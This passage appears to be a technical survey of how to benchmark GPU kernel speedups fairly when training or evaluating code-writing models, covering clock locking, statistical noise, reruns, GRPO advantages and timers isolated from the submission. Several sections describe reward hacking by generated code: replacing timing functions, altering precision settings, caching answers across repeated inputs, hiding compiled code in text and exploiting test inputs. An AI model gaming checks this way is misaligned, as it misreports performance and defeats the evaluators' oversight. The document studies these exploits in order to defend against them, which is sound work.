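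With layout randomized, O3 differed detectably from O2 in 9 of 18 programs, and in three of those nine it was slower. Over the whole set, Curtsinger and Berger could not distinguish the benefit of O3 from noise. The tool slowed the median program by 6.7%, which does little harm to a comparison because it slows both versions by a similar amount. Having to put every submission through a special compiler is a bigger obstacle, and the version they tested could not handle C++ programs that use exceptions, a common way of reporting errors. Varying the environment size and link order between repeated runs is cruder but needs no such tool.

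### Clocks, power and caches on GPUs

GPU clocks can vary even more than CPU clocks. *What Irregularity Costs* records one session in which the GPU clock went from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz, a larger change than several of the differences between programming languages that the harness was meant to measure.

In a more ordinary case, Fiser and Jodłowski timed a matrix-multiplication kernel on an RTX 4000. It took 4.27 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.67%. As the chip warmed from 66 to 75 °C, its clock fell from 1,575 to 1,410 MHz, and the driver reported that the power limit was limiting the clock. Locking the clock at its default of 1,215 MHz cut the standard deviation by about nine tenths, to 0.39%, but made the kernel take 18% longer, at 5.05 milliseconds.

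Chu and Li (2026), in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*, put the usual drift with an unlocked clock at 5 to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. They add that an unlocked clock can systematically favour an optimized program, which often does less arithmetic than its baseline and so draws less power. The GPU can then hold a higher clock, and the measured speedup is larger than the code change would give at a fixed clock.

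On NVIDIA hardware, an administrator locks the clocks with the command-line utility nvidia-smi. NVIDIA recommends fixing both the core and memory clocks, and advises against relying on a Windows graphics function that fixes only the core clock. A lock does not override the GPU's own protection, as a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How to force/lock SM and Memory clocks on RTX 5090 (Headless Linux)* explains, so the frequency has to be one the chip can sustain. To find that frequency, Chu and Li's tool runs a heavy matrix multiplication for about a second and a half and takes the median clock. It then locks the GPU at that frequency for both the baseline and the optimized program. The run is a short test of heat, since the clock in Fiser and Jodłowski's log was still falling after a dozen readings.

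A power cap cannot replace a clock lock. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), a cap takes effect only when the GPU would otherwise draw more power than the limit, and the driver still sets the clock.

Input values can change a kernel's speed. Sul and Ré report in *ThunderKittens 2.0* that kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library beat theirs by 100 to 150 trillion operations per second whenever they used CUTLASS's own profiler. By default, the profiler rounded the input values to whole numbers. Such inputs flip fewer bits in the chip's transistors, so the GPU uses less power and is less likely to throttle its clock. Sul and Ré found that benchmark design, including the choice of input values, how to clear the cache and where to place the timing events, could shift results by up to 10%.

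Their own procedure gives every kernel bit-for-bit identical random inputs. It runs each kernel 500 times before timing so that power draw settles, and leaves the GPU idle for half a second between kernels so that it cools. Input values affect speed through throttling, so locking the clock low enough to avoid throttling should also remove most of that effect.

The usual way to clear a GPU's cache between runs is to overwrite a large buffer, which pushes the old data out. Sul and Ré found that this clearing itself made the measured times noticeably longer. They instead rotate through several sets of inputs that total at least three times the cache's size, so that each set displaces the one before. Either method can support a fair comparison if the harness treats both programs alike, but times from one method are not comparable with times from the other.

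### The SOL-ExecBench protocol

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench combines most of the GPU controls. Lin and colleagues run it on servers with eight B200 GPUs. They lock each GPU's core clock at 1,500 MHz and allow one benchmark at a time on each GPU. A submission then goes through these steps:

1. The harness starts a separate process, compiles the submission there, and enforces a 300-second time limit.
2. It compares the submission's output with that of the reference on several sets of random inputs.
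3. It runs the kernel ten times without counting the results.
4. It times 50 runs with CUDA events. Before each one, it fills a 256 MB buffer with zeros to clear the cache and copies the inputs to new memory addresses.
5. It carries out three such trials, 150 timed runs in all, and reports the mean.

The buffer is about twice the size of the B200's cache. The new addresses also prevent a submission from using memory locations to recognize inputs it has already processed.

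SOL-ExecBench can use only ten warm-up runs because its clock is already locked, so the warm-up only has to cover initialization. Ten runs of a 50-microsecond kernel last half a millisecond, far too short to heat the chip. Sul and Ré use 500 runs, and *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system that optimizes kernels for Intel GPUs, uses 200 by default, partly to stabilize the clock. Locking the clock also suits SOL-ExecBench's speed-of-light bounds, because a GPU's maximum arithmetic rate depends on its clock frequency.

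AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes a different way to time short kernels. After ten warm-up runs, the harness records repeated calls of the kernel in a CUDA graph, enough to fill about a millisecond. It times 100 replays of the graph and divides by the number of calls, which nearly eliminates launch overhead. If the recording fails, the harness times individual calls instead, so a baseline and a submission may be timed by different methods. The harness flags these cases, and AMD advises treating their speedups as suspect.

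Running one benchmark at a time per GPU is slow when thousands of submissions are waiting. Feng and colleagues speed this up by reserving the GPU only for the part of each job that needs it, such as the timed loop. This kept even the worst timing errors close to those of jobs with a GPU to themselves. They compared only kernels that ran longer than a millisecond, because the timings of shorter ones varied substantially from run to run even when nothing else was using the GPU.

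### Whether a locked clock measures the right machine

Few people deploy software on machines with locked clocks. The GPUs tested in *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) mostly ran 5 to 16% above their official boost clock, a guaranteed minimum, while their memory bandwidth matched the specification. Locking the core at a low frequency therefore slows arithmetic but not memory.

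This shift can change which of two programs is faster, because a program limited by arithmetic speeds up and slows down with the clock, while one limited by memory hardly does. In *Evaluation of DVFS techniques on modern HPC processors and accelerators* (2017), the running time of one memory-limited routine changed by about 4% when the CPU clock changed by a factor of two. Suppose program A is limited by arithmetic and takes 10 milliseconds at 1,800 MHz, while program B is limited by memory and takes 11 milliseconds at any clock speed. At 1,500 MHz, A takes 12 milliseconds, so B is faster.

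Nishizawa, Kawai and Ren (2026) produced a reversal of this kind on real hardware in *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers*. They compared two implementations of the same fluid-dynamics calculation, one of which stores more intermediate results in memory. At one problem size, the memory-heavy version took 5.0% less time than the other on a GB200 but 6.9% more on an older A100. When they restricted the number of active processing units on the A100, the memory-heavy version became the faster one there too. They didn't change the clock, but lowering the core clock also slows arithmetic relative to memory access.

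Measurements from a quiet machine can also mislead. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) compares two memory-clock settings on a device with its GPU clock held near 1,020 MHz. Profiled in isolation, each matrix kernel ran 8% faster at the higher setting. In deployment, the average kernel time was 12.4% longer at that setting, and kernel times varied far more. The GPU's clock and temperature were practically the same at both settings, so throttling does not explain the difference. The paper's tentative explanation is sporadic stalls in the memory system that isolated profiling doesn't capture.

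One reply to the objection is to lock the GPU at the speed it sustains under load, as Chu and Li do, which is closer to real use than a low default. Their method still excludes the speedup that users with unlocked hardware would get when an efficient program draws less power and the GPU can run at a higher clock speed. Whether the reward should include that speedup depends on what the designer wants the policy to learn.

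Marr (2026), in *pitfalls of benchmarking on modern systems*, concedes that reviewers may call a controlled setup unrealistic, but argues that being able to explain a result often matters more than realism. This argument is especially strong in training, where an unexplained 10% difference in running time affects the reward directly, whether it comes from better code or a cooler chip. It doesn't help when locking the clock frequency makes the wrong program appear faster. For close results, a harness could time both programs again at a second frequency, or on a machine configured like the ones that will run the code.

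Locking the clock also needs administrator rights, which many users of shared machines don't have. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, lets users set a GPU's power cap but not its clock. Consumer cards offer less control than datacentre ones, according to the NVIDIA forum reply. Re-benchmarking reduces this problem because only the scoring machines need the lock, and the episodes can run on ordinary rented hardware. The submission should never have administrator rights, since it could use them to undo the lock.

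If the clock can't be locked, a harness can alternate between the versions being timed. *What Irregularity Costs* runs each version in turn within every repetition and rotates which one goes first, so that a slow drift in the clock affects all of them about equally. It then compares the first half of each version's timings with the second half to check whether the alternation worked.

*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) shows that alternating programs, in pairs or in small randomly ordered blocks, can give biased results however many blocks the harness runs, if one run changes the machine's state for the next. For example, when the baseline and the submission run in randomly ordered pairs, the run just before a submission's run is the baseline three times out of four. If the baseline heats the chip more than the submission does, the submission starts on a hot chip more often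 than the baseline does, and adding pairs does not change that proportion. A harness can at least log the clock speed during every run, which normally needs no special rights, and repeat any run in which the speed changed.

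## The statistics of confirming a speedup by a second measurement

Some timing noise remains even on a machine with locked clocks and no other work. The errors roughly cancel on average, because a reading is about as likely to be too slow as too fast. But a harness that keeps the fastest of many readings, or only those above a speedup threshold, tends to select readings that erred on the fast side, and so overstates the speedup. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An independent second measurement corrects it, because the error in the first reading does not carry over.

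### The best of sixteen

Suppose a policy writes 16 versions of a program, none of them faster than the baseline. The harness measures each speedup once, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 3%, and accepts any version that appears at least 5% faster. A version passes if its error exceeds 1.67 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 4.8%. The probability that at least one of the 16 passes is

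1 − (1 − 0.048)^16 ≈ 0.54.

More often than not, then, the harness will report a speedup that does not exist.

If each version must also pass a rerun whose measurement error is independent of the first, its chance of passing both falls to 0.048 × 0.048, or about 0.23%. The chance that at least one of the 16 passes both is then about 3.6%. The second test also rejects some real improvements. A program that is truly 5% faster passes one test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. For a program that is truly 10% faster, the figures are 95% and 91%.

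Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the overstatement. They studied AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version, but the formula also applies to timings with normal errors. Suppose K candidates have true speedups that vary with standard deviation s, and independent measurement errors with standard deviation e. The best reading is then too high, on average, by

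κ e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.77 for K = 16. In the example s is zero, so the best of the 16 appears 5.3% faster on average, all of it noise. If the true speedups also varied by 3%, the overstatement would be 3.8%, and if they varied by 30% it would be only 0.5%. The problem is worst when the candidates hardly differ, as with small refinements to code that is already fast.

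A threshold creates the same bias with only one candidate. If a program is 3% slower than the baseline and the harness accepts anything that measures faster, the program passes about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the error in its favour averages 4.6% when it passes, so the harness records an average gain of about 1.6% for code that is slower.

The harness should report only the speedup measured in the rerun. In the example, the winner's measured speedup averages 5.3% on the first timing and zero on the rerun, so averaging the two would keep half the bias. Selecting the fastest of many reruns also introduces bias. If a training run reruns 10,000 submissions that are no faster than the baseline, the fastest rerun will look nearly 12% faster on average, and anyone who wants to publish that result has to time the submission again.

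In a search that builds on its own best result, a lucky reading also distorts the next decision. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes this effect in the scores of AI agents. Three accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. If the inflated score becomes the baseline, a harmless change looks worse and the search rejects it. The paper's remedy is to measure each newly accepted version again before judging the next candidate.

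Confirmation corrects the reported number, but it doesn't necessarily improve the search. Hu and Tang tested a rule that chose a winner on half of the test items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over 32 paired runs, searches with this rule ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below searches that kept whatever scored better. This result may not carry over to timing, because their rule had to split a fixed set of items, whereas a rerun adds a measurement. Their test on 64 items that the search had never used is a closer parallel. It removed the average bias in the reported gain, but the typical error was still 5.7 points, down from 15.5.

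### When the errors are correlated

The 3.6% figure holds only if the two errors are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the winner's expected error on the rerun is ρ times its error on the first timing. The chance that at least one of the 16 passes both tests rises to about 17% with a correlation of 0.5, and back to 54% with a correlation of 1, because the rerun then repeats the first reading.

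Reusing the baseline's old time correlates the errors in the first and second measured speedups. Each speedup contains one error from the baseline and one from the submission. If the two are equally large and the rerun times only the submission, the speedups share half of their error variance, and the correlation is 0.5. A lucky memory layout can also persist into the rerun and affect both measurements.

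More repetitions do not remove an error that every run shares. *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* (Chen and Revels, 2016) shows that if a delay occurs in every run, the average settles on the true time plus the delay, however long the benchmark continues. A purely statistical correction cannot remove a shared error either. The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects a winner's result for selection bias without measuring it again, but it cannot reveal that the timer was wrong for every candidate.

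Correlation between the baseline and the submission within one timing is useful, however, because a disturbance that slows both cancels in the ratio. A harness has to check that this happens. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes AI agents that optimized three kernels on shared FuriosaAI accelerators. The loop submitted each candidate and the current best version one second apart so that the same noise would affect both. Over 1,354 pairs, the correlation between their errors was −0.001. The job scheduler did not show which device ran each job, and the two jobs ran at the same time in only 35% of the pairs that Chun could check.

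### How GRPO magnifies timing noise

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy attempts the same task several times. It computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely.

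Four submissions that are exactly as fast as the baseline might measure 0.98, 1.01, 1.03 and 0.98. Their average is 1.00 and their standard deviation about 0.024, so their advantages are −0.8, +0.4, +1.2 and −0.8. Four submissions with real speedups of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.8 would get the same advantages, and so would four equal submissions measuring 0.9998, 1.0001, 1.0003 and 0.9998 on a machine with a hundredth of the noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, states that in general the squared advantages in a group of G attempts add up to G − 1, unless all the rewards are equal.

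A quieter machine helps when the submissions differ in speed, because the differences then outweigh the noise. When they are equally fast, the division turns the remaining noise into a full-size training signal. A rerun doesn't prevent this, because its errors go through the same division.

Chance decides which submission gains, so these updates tend to cancel over many groups, but they make training erratic until they do. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the estimated update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Errors caused by a particular way of writing the code, such as a timing exploit, do not cancel, and GRPO consistently reinforces the code that causes them.

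One remedy is to leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on writing tasks, where another model supplied a noisy reward. Leaving it out raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change made little difference in mathematics, where the reward only marked answers right or wrong. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trained a model to write GPU kernels, also turned off this normalization. It also capped the speed part of the reward so that timing jitter could not outweigh correctness.

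Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks. If that is 0.5, the submission measured at 1.03 gets an advantage of 0.06 instead of 1.2.

Rounding the speedups can turn small differences into ties, which produce no training signal. But a reading that just reaches the next step gets a large training signal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates the advantages for eight attempts, seven with equal rewards and one that is a single step higher. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if one attempt had succeeded and seven had failed. The advantages are the same for steps of 0.01 and for much coarser stepped rewards such as CUDA Agent's, although noise pushes a reading across a wide step less often.

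### CUDA-L1's measurement protocol

CUDA-L1 used GRPO with its division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Li and colleagues found that timing noise was especially harmful to training stability, so they used an unusually thorough measurement procedure.

Each evaluation ran alone on an A100 GPU, because sharing the GPU made the timings much more variable even when it seemed lightly used. In every round, the harness ran the reference program and the candidate in random order, since the program that runs second tends to benefit from warm caches. It repeated this for 30 minutes per candidate, completing between tens of thousands and a million rounds, depending on the kernel.

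The harness divided the speedups from these rounds into seven buckets and averaged each bucket. It discarded the evaluation if the variance between the buckets exceeded 0.005. Otherwise it took the median of the seven averages, so that one disturbed bucket could not shift the result far. It then rounded the result towards 1 to two decimal places, so that 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00.

The variance limit of 0.005 is looser than it looks for small speedups. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.071, so the bucket averages of a program with no speedup can vary by about 7%. If they are independent and normally distributed, their median has a standard deviation of about 3.2%, slightly more than the noise in the example of 16 versions. Most 30-minute evaluations probably varied much less, but the limit does not guarantee it.

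The same limit is strict for large speedups. If a program is ten times as fast as the reference and its bucket averages vary by 2%, their variance is 0.04 and the harness discards the evaluation. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026), which tests kernels for devices outside data centres, avoids this by using a relative limit. For the baseline's times, the candidate's times and the speedups, variation must not exceed 5% of the median. The measure of variation is based on the typical distance from the median, so a few outliers hardly affect it.

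The harness timed a candidate again, on another GPU of the same type, only if its speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous best. It accepted the result if the second reading differed from the first by less than 10%. The comparison with the previous best only matters while that best is below 1.5, because twice any higher figure is already above 3.

This check catches large chance outliers but leaves small speedups unchecked. A false gain of 5% almost never triggers the rerun, so the protocol does nothing about the 54% in the example. Three quarters of CUDA-L1's finished programs had speedups of 2.25 or less, too small for the first condition to apply. Lowering the trigger wouldn't be enough. Readings of 1.05 and 1.00 differ by less than 10%, so the harness would still accept a gain that the second GPU did not reproduce. For small speedups, the rule should require the second reading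 to clear the threshold on its own.

Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, tested a configuration for a language-model server that gave a speedup of 1.174× on one machine and 1.005× on another with the same hardware model. The readings differ by 14%, so CUDA-L1's tolerance would have rejected the result, but a speedup of 1.174× would not normally have triggered CUDA-L1's check. Chen's protocol requires a retest on a second machine before a candidate's final acceptance, whatever its speedup.

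The rerun would also confirm false speedups from any exploit in the code itself, including the extra streams that CUDA-L1's own model used. Chen instead sends every speedup above 10× to a human reviewer. The review caught two programs that appeared to be 61,000 times as fast as the reference. They were supposed to compute a family of functions that change only negative numbers, but all the test inputs happened to be positive, so the programs passed by returning the input unchanged.

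### Means, medians and minima

CUDA-L1 computed its final scores by averaging the speedups from 20 minutes of rounds instead of taking their median. Averaging ratios adds its own bias. Suppose two programs are equally fast, and in ten rounds, interruptions double the baseline's time in one round and the submission's time in another. Eight of the speedups are 1, one is 2 and one is 0.5. Their average is 1.05 even though neither program is faster, while their median is 1.00. Chun averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a doubling and a halving cancel exactly.

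When running times cluster around two values, the median can jump from one cluster to the other between trials. Chen and Revels saw this in benchmarks for the programming language Julia, and the mean jumped as well. The minimum stayed around a single value in every case they observed. They argue that interruptions can only delay a program, so the shortest time contains the least error.

The argument for using the minimum time assumes that the clock speed is under control. On a processor with a varying clock, the minimum comes from the run with the highest boost. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* adds that the minimum works only if disturbances are rare and do not depend on what happened before. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the baseline and the submission need the same number of runs.

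The choice of summary statistic also affects which tricks can raise a submission's score. If a submission did the real work in 49 of 50 runs and returned a saved answer in the other, the minimum would be the time of the fake run, but the median would barely change. The median would also exclude the time spent on slow clean-up work if a submission postponed it to every twentieth call, and only the mean would include it. A harness can score by the median and flag any submission whose mean or minimum gives a very different speedup.

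### Fixed thresholds and confidence intervals

A fixed threshold gives less protection against false speedups when timings are noisier. In *SWE-Perf* (2025), a benchmark in which models speed up real software repositories, running times varied by 11% on average. With that much noise, about a third of unchanged programs would pass a 5% speedup threshold on a single measurement, even if the baseline's time were known exactly.

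On a steadier machine, a fixed threshold mainly rejects real gains. At first, a change by Chun's agents had to gain 3% to count, but most single changes to one of the kernels gained only 1.5 to 3%. Late in the project, repeated readings of the best version typically varied by 0.2 to 0.7%, so a better test could detect much smaller improvements.

The harness can adapt to the noise by computing a confidence interval for the speedup and accepting the submission only if the lower end is above 1. The upper end does not matter for this decision, so *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* recommends a one-sided bound, which needs fewer runs. *FormulaCode* (2026) is particularly strict in choosing its benchmark tasks. It requires a human expert's improvement to pass a test that compares the ranks of the running times before and after, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. If there are too few runs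 for that test, the 99% confidence intervals must not overlap. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), which uses a much simpler noise filter, most of the correct patches that models wrote had no effect distinguishable from noise.

Chun's later rule used 11 pairs of runs in alternating order. A candidate passed if its average gain was at least 1.64 times the standard error and at least 0.5%. One change that passed cut a kernel's cycle count from 241,250 to 234,468, a 2.8% reduction that would have been too small to pass under the old threshold.

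The cutoff of 1.64 lets through 5% of candidates with no real gain only if the standard error is known precisely. Chun puts the actual rate at 7 to 9% for tests with 5 to 11 pairs. The correct cutoff is 1.81 for 11 pairs and 2.13 for 5. Chun's loop could also stop a test after 5 pairs if the result looked clear, which raises the error rate further.

Testing many candidates also raises the chance of confirming a false speedup, unless the harness divides the permitted error rate among them (the Bonferroni correction). For the 16 versions with 3% noise and one timing each, keeping the overall error rate at 5% would require raising the speedup threshold from 5% to about 8.2%. More runs per version allow a lower threshold, but halving the smallest detectable gain takes about four times as many runs.

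Confidence intervals have the opposite weakness when there are many runs. After a million rounds, the interval can exclude 1 because of a 0.1% gain or a small bias that every round shares. *SWE-Perf* therefore combines the two kinds of rule by running each program 20 times, applying a rank test, and requiring a gain of at least 5%.

An acceptance rule also needs a verdict for unclear cases. Chun's test had only "pass" and "flat", and the 110 flat results included four candidates that were clearly slower. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* has the harness give no verdict when the evidence is too weak. In training, a harness could give every submission with an unclear result the reward for exactly matching the baseline. Most groups of equally fast submissions would then tie, so GRPO would have no noise to magnify. A false pass would still break the tie and receive a large advantage.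 In a group of 16 like the example's, that would happen 54% of the time with a single timing, but only 3.6% if an independent rerun also had to pass.

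## Timing code from outside the process that runs it

A second measurement corrects chance errors, but not a reading that the submission has tampered with. A harness can prevent tampering by running its timer outside the submission's process. However, the further the timer is from the code, the more its readings include besides the code's own running time.

### What the timer shares with the submission

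The operating system stops one process from writing into another's memory, but it doesn't protect code from other code in the same process. Most GPU-kernel benchmarks import the submission as a Python module, so it runs in the same interpreter as the harness. Python looks up most functions by name each time they are called, so any code in the process can assign a different function to that name. Python's inspection tools also let a function access the variables of the code that called it. According to the PyPI page for *PyGPUBench*, a library for timing GPU kernels, these two features make every benchmarking tool written in Python vulnerable.

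The process also has settings that affect all the code in it. Tam and colleagues report that some candidates changed PyTorch's global precision settings, which apply to the reference program as well. Their harness restores the required settings before it times the reference.

A harness can check for tampering from inside the process. The auditing tool in *KernelAudit* (2026) records the identities of the timing functions before it imports a candidate, and fails the candidate if it changed them. A second test compares timings with and without a command that waits for outstanding GPU work. If the difference is suspicious, the tool can only withhold its certificate, because a trial on a known positive case did not show that the test could prove a violation. *CANN Bench* also rejects runs whose timing or profiling functions are no longer trusted. These checks catch simple replacements, but they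 run in the same memory as the submission, so a sophisticated submission could alter them too.

### A compiled timer in the same process

PyGPUBench moves the timer out of Python but keeps it in the submission's process. Since CUDA events only work in the process that launches the kernel, a fully separate timer would have to rely on a much coarser measurement. PyGPUBench therefore puts its main timing logic in a compiled C++ extension, which is much harder to manipulate than Python code. A benchmark then runs as follows:

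1. A trusted Python process creates a temporary file for the results and starts a second Python process for the benchmark.
2. Before any submitted code runs, the second process removes the file's name from the file system. The C++ code can still write to the file, but the submission cannot open it by name.
3. The harness generates the inputs in advance and moves them to GPU memory that PyTorch has no record of. It copies them back just before the kernel runs.
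4. The copying leaves the inputs in the GPU's cache, so the harness clears the cache. During this short gap, background work started by the submission could read the inputs early. The harness therefore leaves wrong values in less than 1% of the data and corrects them only after clearing the cache.
5. The kernel runs, and a checking kernel follows immediately, which leaves little time to finish the work after the timer has stopped. It checks the blocks of output in random order, so a submission cannot rely on writing the last blocks late.
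6. The C++ code writes the timings to the file, and the original Python process reads them.

The project page discloses the weaknesses. The timer and the submission still share an address space, a short gap remains before the launch, and the corrected values are in the cache when the kernel starts. The checking kernel can also slow the submission slightly, because it starts using memory while the last part of the submission's kernel is still running.

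The design also assumes that a reward-hacking language model is unlikely to write a compiled extension with sophisticated low-level exploits. This assumption looks fragile, since Lin and colleagues found submissions with ready-made machine code hidden in text. Those submissions were evading source review rather than attacking a compiled timer, but they show that models do submit compiled code. The page describes version 0.0.2, dated 21 February (Schultheis, 2026, *PyPI recent updates for pygpubench*). At least one bypass of PyGPUBench is publicly known. The GitHub user josusanmartin (2026) proposed a partial fix in March and wrote that a full one would require redesigning how the library authenticates results.

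### A parent process

Running each submission in its own process keeps one submission's leftover state from affecting the next and lets the harness stop a program that hangs, but it doesn't necessarily protect the timer. SOL-ExecBench and *KernelZero* both use separate processes, but they time the kernel with CUDA events inside the submission's process. SOL-ExecBench's harness also sends the reference outputs to that process, so the submission may be able to read the right answers from memory.

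To protect the timer, the parent process has to read the clock itself, once when it starts the child process and again when the child finishes. The submission cannot alter that clock without special permissions. But the measured time includes starting Python, loading libraries and setting up the GPU. Feng and colleagues found that GPU set-up alone takes hundreds of milliseconds per command.

The parent can exclude most of the start-up time by waiting until the child reports that it is ready before sending the input and starting the clock. The child may do any preparation beforehand, as long as it cannot predict the input. The measured time then includes the exchange of messages instead of the start-up. According to Feng and colleagues, waking a sleeping thread takes several microseconds, which is small for a one-second program but large for a 20-microsecond kernel.

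KREX, Feng and colleagues' own system, could be adapted to combine separation with CUDA events. On NVIDIA hardware, the submission runs in a client process, which forwards its GPU calls through shared memory to a second, long-lived process that holds the GPU context and passes the calls to the driver. Feng and colleagues built this to avoid repeated set-up, not to stop cheating, and the client program still decides where the timing events go. But a trusted program in the second process could place its own events around the forwarded kernel launches. The submission's Python code would then have no access to the timer's memory, although its kernels would still share a GPU context with the timing code.

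Forwarding added little error for longer kernels. On NVIDIA H20 GPUs, with one command at a time and kernels longer than a millisecond, 95% of KREX's timings were no more than 1.2% above those of an ordinary run. For repeats of the ordinary run, the figure was 0.9%. Reusing contexts reduced accuracy more on AMD GPUs, so Feng and colleagues turned off context reuse there.

### The operating system's accounting

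A parent process that measures only the process it started can miss work done by helper processes that the submission starts. The usual Linux command `time` may leave out a helper's CPU time, and stopping the main process may leave the helper running. *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) therefore advises against `time` and recommends control groups. Every new process joins its parent's control group, and the operating system adds up the CPU time and memory of the whole group. With the right permissions, a process cannot leave its group. The harness can also stop every process in the group at the end of a run.

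The BenchExec framework combines control groups with namespaces, which limit what a process can see of the rest of the system. It measures both CPU time, the total time that processor cores spent on the program, and wall time, the time that passed on the clock. If a program needs 8 seconds on one core and a submission divides the work perfectly among four, wall time falls to 2 seconds but CPU time stays at 8. Wall time is therefore the better basis for rewarding speed, while CPU time can reveal work done in helper processes.

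Several competitions for automated reasoning and software verification use BenchExec. Its designers assume the tested program is not trying to sabotage the measurement, and they exclude programs that compute on a GPU. CPU time would miss most of a GPU kernel's work. For a GPU program, control groups mainly help contain the processes, and the timing has to come from a wall clock or GPU events.

### A client that times the whole system

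A client can also send requests to a running system and time the responses. RealisticTritonBench uses this approach for 31 tasks taken from code changes to AI frameworks. The model being tested writes a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and the harness installs it in the framework. A client in a separate process then measures how long a language model running on that framework takes to produce its first token (a word or piece of a word) and each later one.

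Huang and colleagues argue that timing code from outside its process protects against hidden work, caching and tampering. Saved or stale results soon cause errors because the kernel runs thousands of times on changing data and later calculations use its output. The kernel's process cannot overwrite the timer. They base their case on the design and one illustrative attack, not on a count of attempts to break it. A submission could still have a chance to reuse results if the client sent the same requests repeatedly.

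Testing the whole system also reveals errors that testing a single kernel would miss. One generated kernel added partial results in a different order and rounded them differently from the expert's version. It passed every unit test, but the tiny errors accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of steps, and the language model's score on a mathematics test fell.

The disadvantage of timing from outside the process is that small gains are harder to detect. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the time per token, making the kernel twice as fast reduces the time per token by 2.5%, and making it 5% faster reduces it by only about 0.25%. Huang and colleagues averaged three runs and report a variation of about 1% in their measurements. If that is the standard deviation of a single run, each version would need about 128 runs for a 0.25% gain to be twice the standard deviation of the measured difference.

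A submission counts as successful if both of its speedups over the expert's version are at least 0.98 and it passes the correctness and accuracy checks. The threshold is below 1 to allow for noise. In the 5% example, a kernel could therefore take about 41% longer than the expert's and still pass. This threshold is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether a change is fit for use, but it makes a poor reward for small improvements to one kernel.

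The client can also run on another machine and use that machine's clock, which stays separate even if the submission takes over the whole scoring machine. The measured time then includes network delays, which vary. A fraction of a millisecond hardly matters for a request that takes seconds, but it is many times the duration of a 20-microsecond kernel.

### How many repetitions an outside timer needs

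Suppose a parent process times a program from start to finish. Start-up takes 200 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, and the program then calls a 20-microsecond kernel n times. A submission that cuts the kernel's running time by 5% saves 1 microsecond per call.

The harness times the baseline and the submission once each. Both times include start-up noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7.1 milliseconds. For the total saving to be twice that,

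n × 0.001 ms ≥ 2 × 7.07 ms, so n ≥ about 14,100.

With that many calls, the faster program has the shorter measured time in about 98% of comparisons, if the start-up errors are normally distributed and other noise is negligible. The calls themselves take only 0.28 seconds.

Restarting the program for every call would be impractical. The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so the harness would need about 200 million pairs of runs. Start-up alone would take about two and a half years at 0.4 seconds per pair.

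Start-up also reduces the apparent speedup. With 14,100 calls, the baseline takes about 482 milliseconds and the submission about 468, a ratio of 1.03 instead of the true 1.05. The harness can correct for this by subtracting the start-up time of an empty program. If it instead subtracted the time the submission takes with no calls, the submission could move work into start-up and have that work subtracted too.

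The required number of calls falls as the kernel runs longer. A 1-millisecond kernel needs about 283, and a program that runs for 0.3 seconds or more needs one. An outside timer therefore works well for whole applications. Starting the timer after the child process reports that it is ready also reduces the number. If the time taken to exchange messages varies by 20 microseconds instead of 5 milliseconds, about 57 calls are enough for the 20-microsecond kernel.

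CUDA events avoid the start-up noise. NVIDIA gives their resolution as half a microsecond, so the saving in one call is about two steps of the timer. Short kernels still need repeated timing. When Feng and colleagues repeated measurements of kernels shorter than 0.1 milliseconds on unshared H20 GPUs, 5% of the new timings were more than 12.1% above the originals.

### Why every input has to be fresh

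If all 14,100 calls use the same input, the submission can save time by solving the problem once and returning the stored answer 14,099 times, much as the eigensolver entry did. The outside clock would be right, but the measured time would include only one solve.

Using a few different inputs reduces the false speedup from saved answers but doesn't eliminate it. If n calls use k different inputs, a submission that saves every answer does the work only k times, so the false speedup can approach n/k. With 14,100 calls and 200 inputs, that is about 70×. The limit falls to 1, meaning no false speedup, only if every call uses a new input.

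SOL-ExecBench uses new memory addresses for every timed run, but this is not enough to prevent caching. The copied values are the same, so a submission can still use them to look up a cached result. Lin and colleagues rely on a language model that reads the code to catch this kind of caching.

At 10 megabytes each, 14,100 fresh inputs take up 141 of the 192 gigabytes of memory on a B200 GPU. If they are all in memory from the start, the submission could process many together, which may be faster than the separate calls the task is meant to measure. The harness can prevent this by releasing one input at a time, but the extra messages then take up a larger share of the measured time. Generating inputs between calls needs less memory, but the timer has to exclude or account for the generation time, and the submission must not be able to alter the generator.

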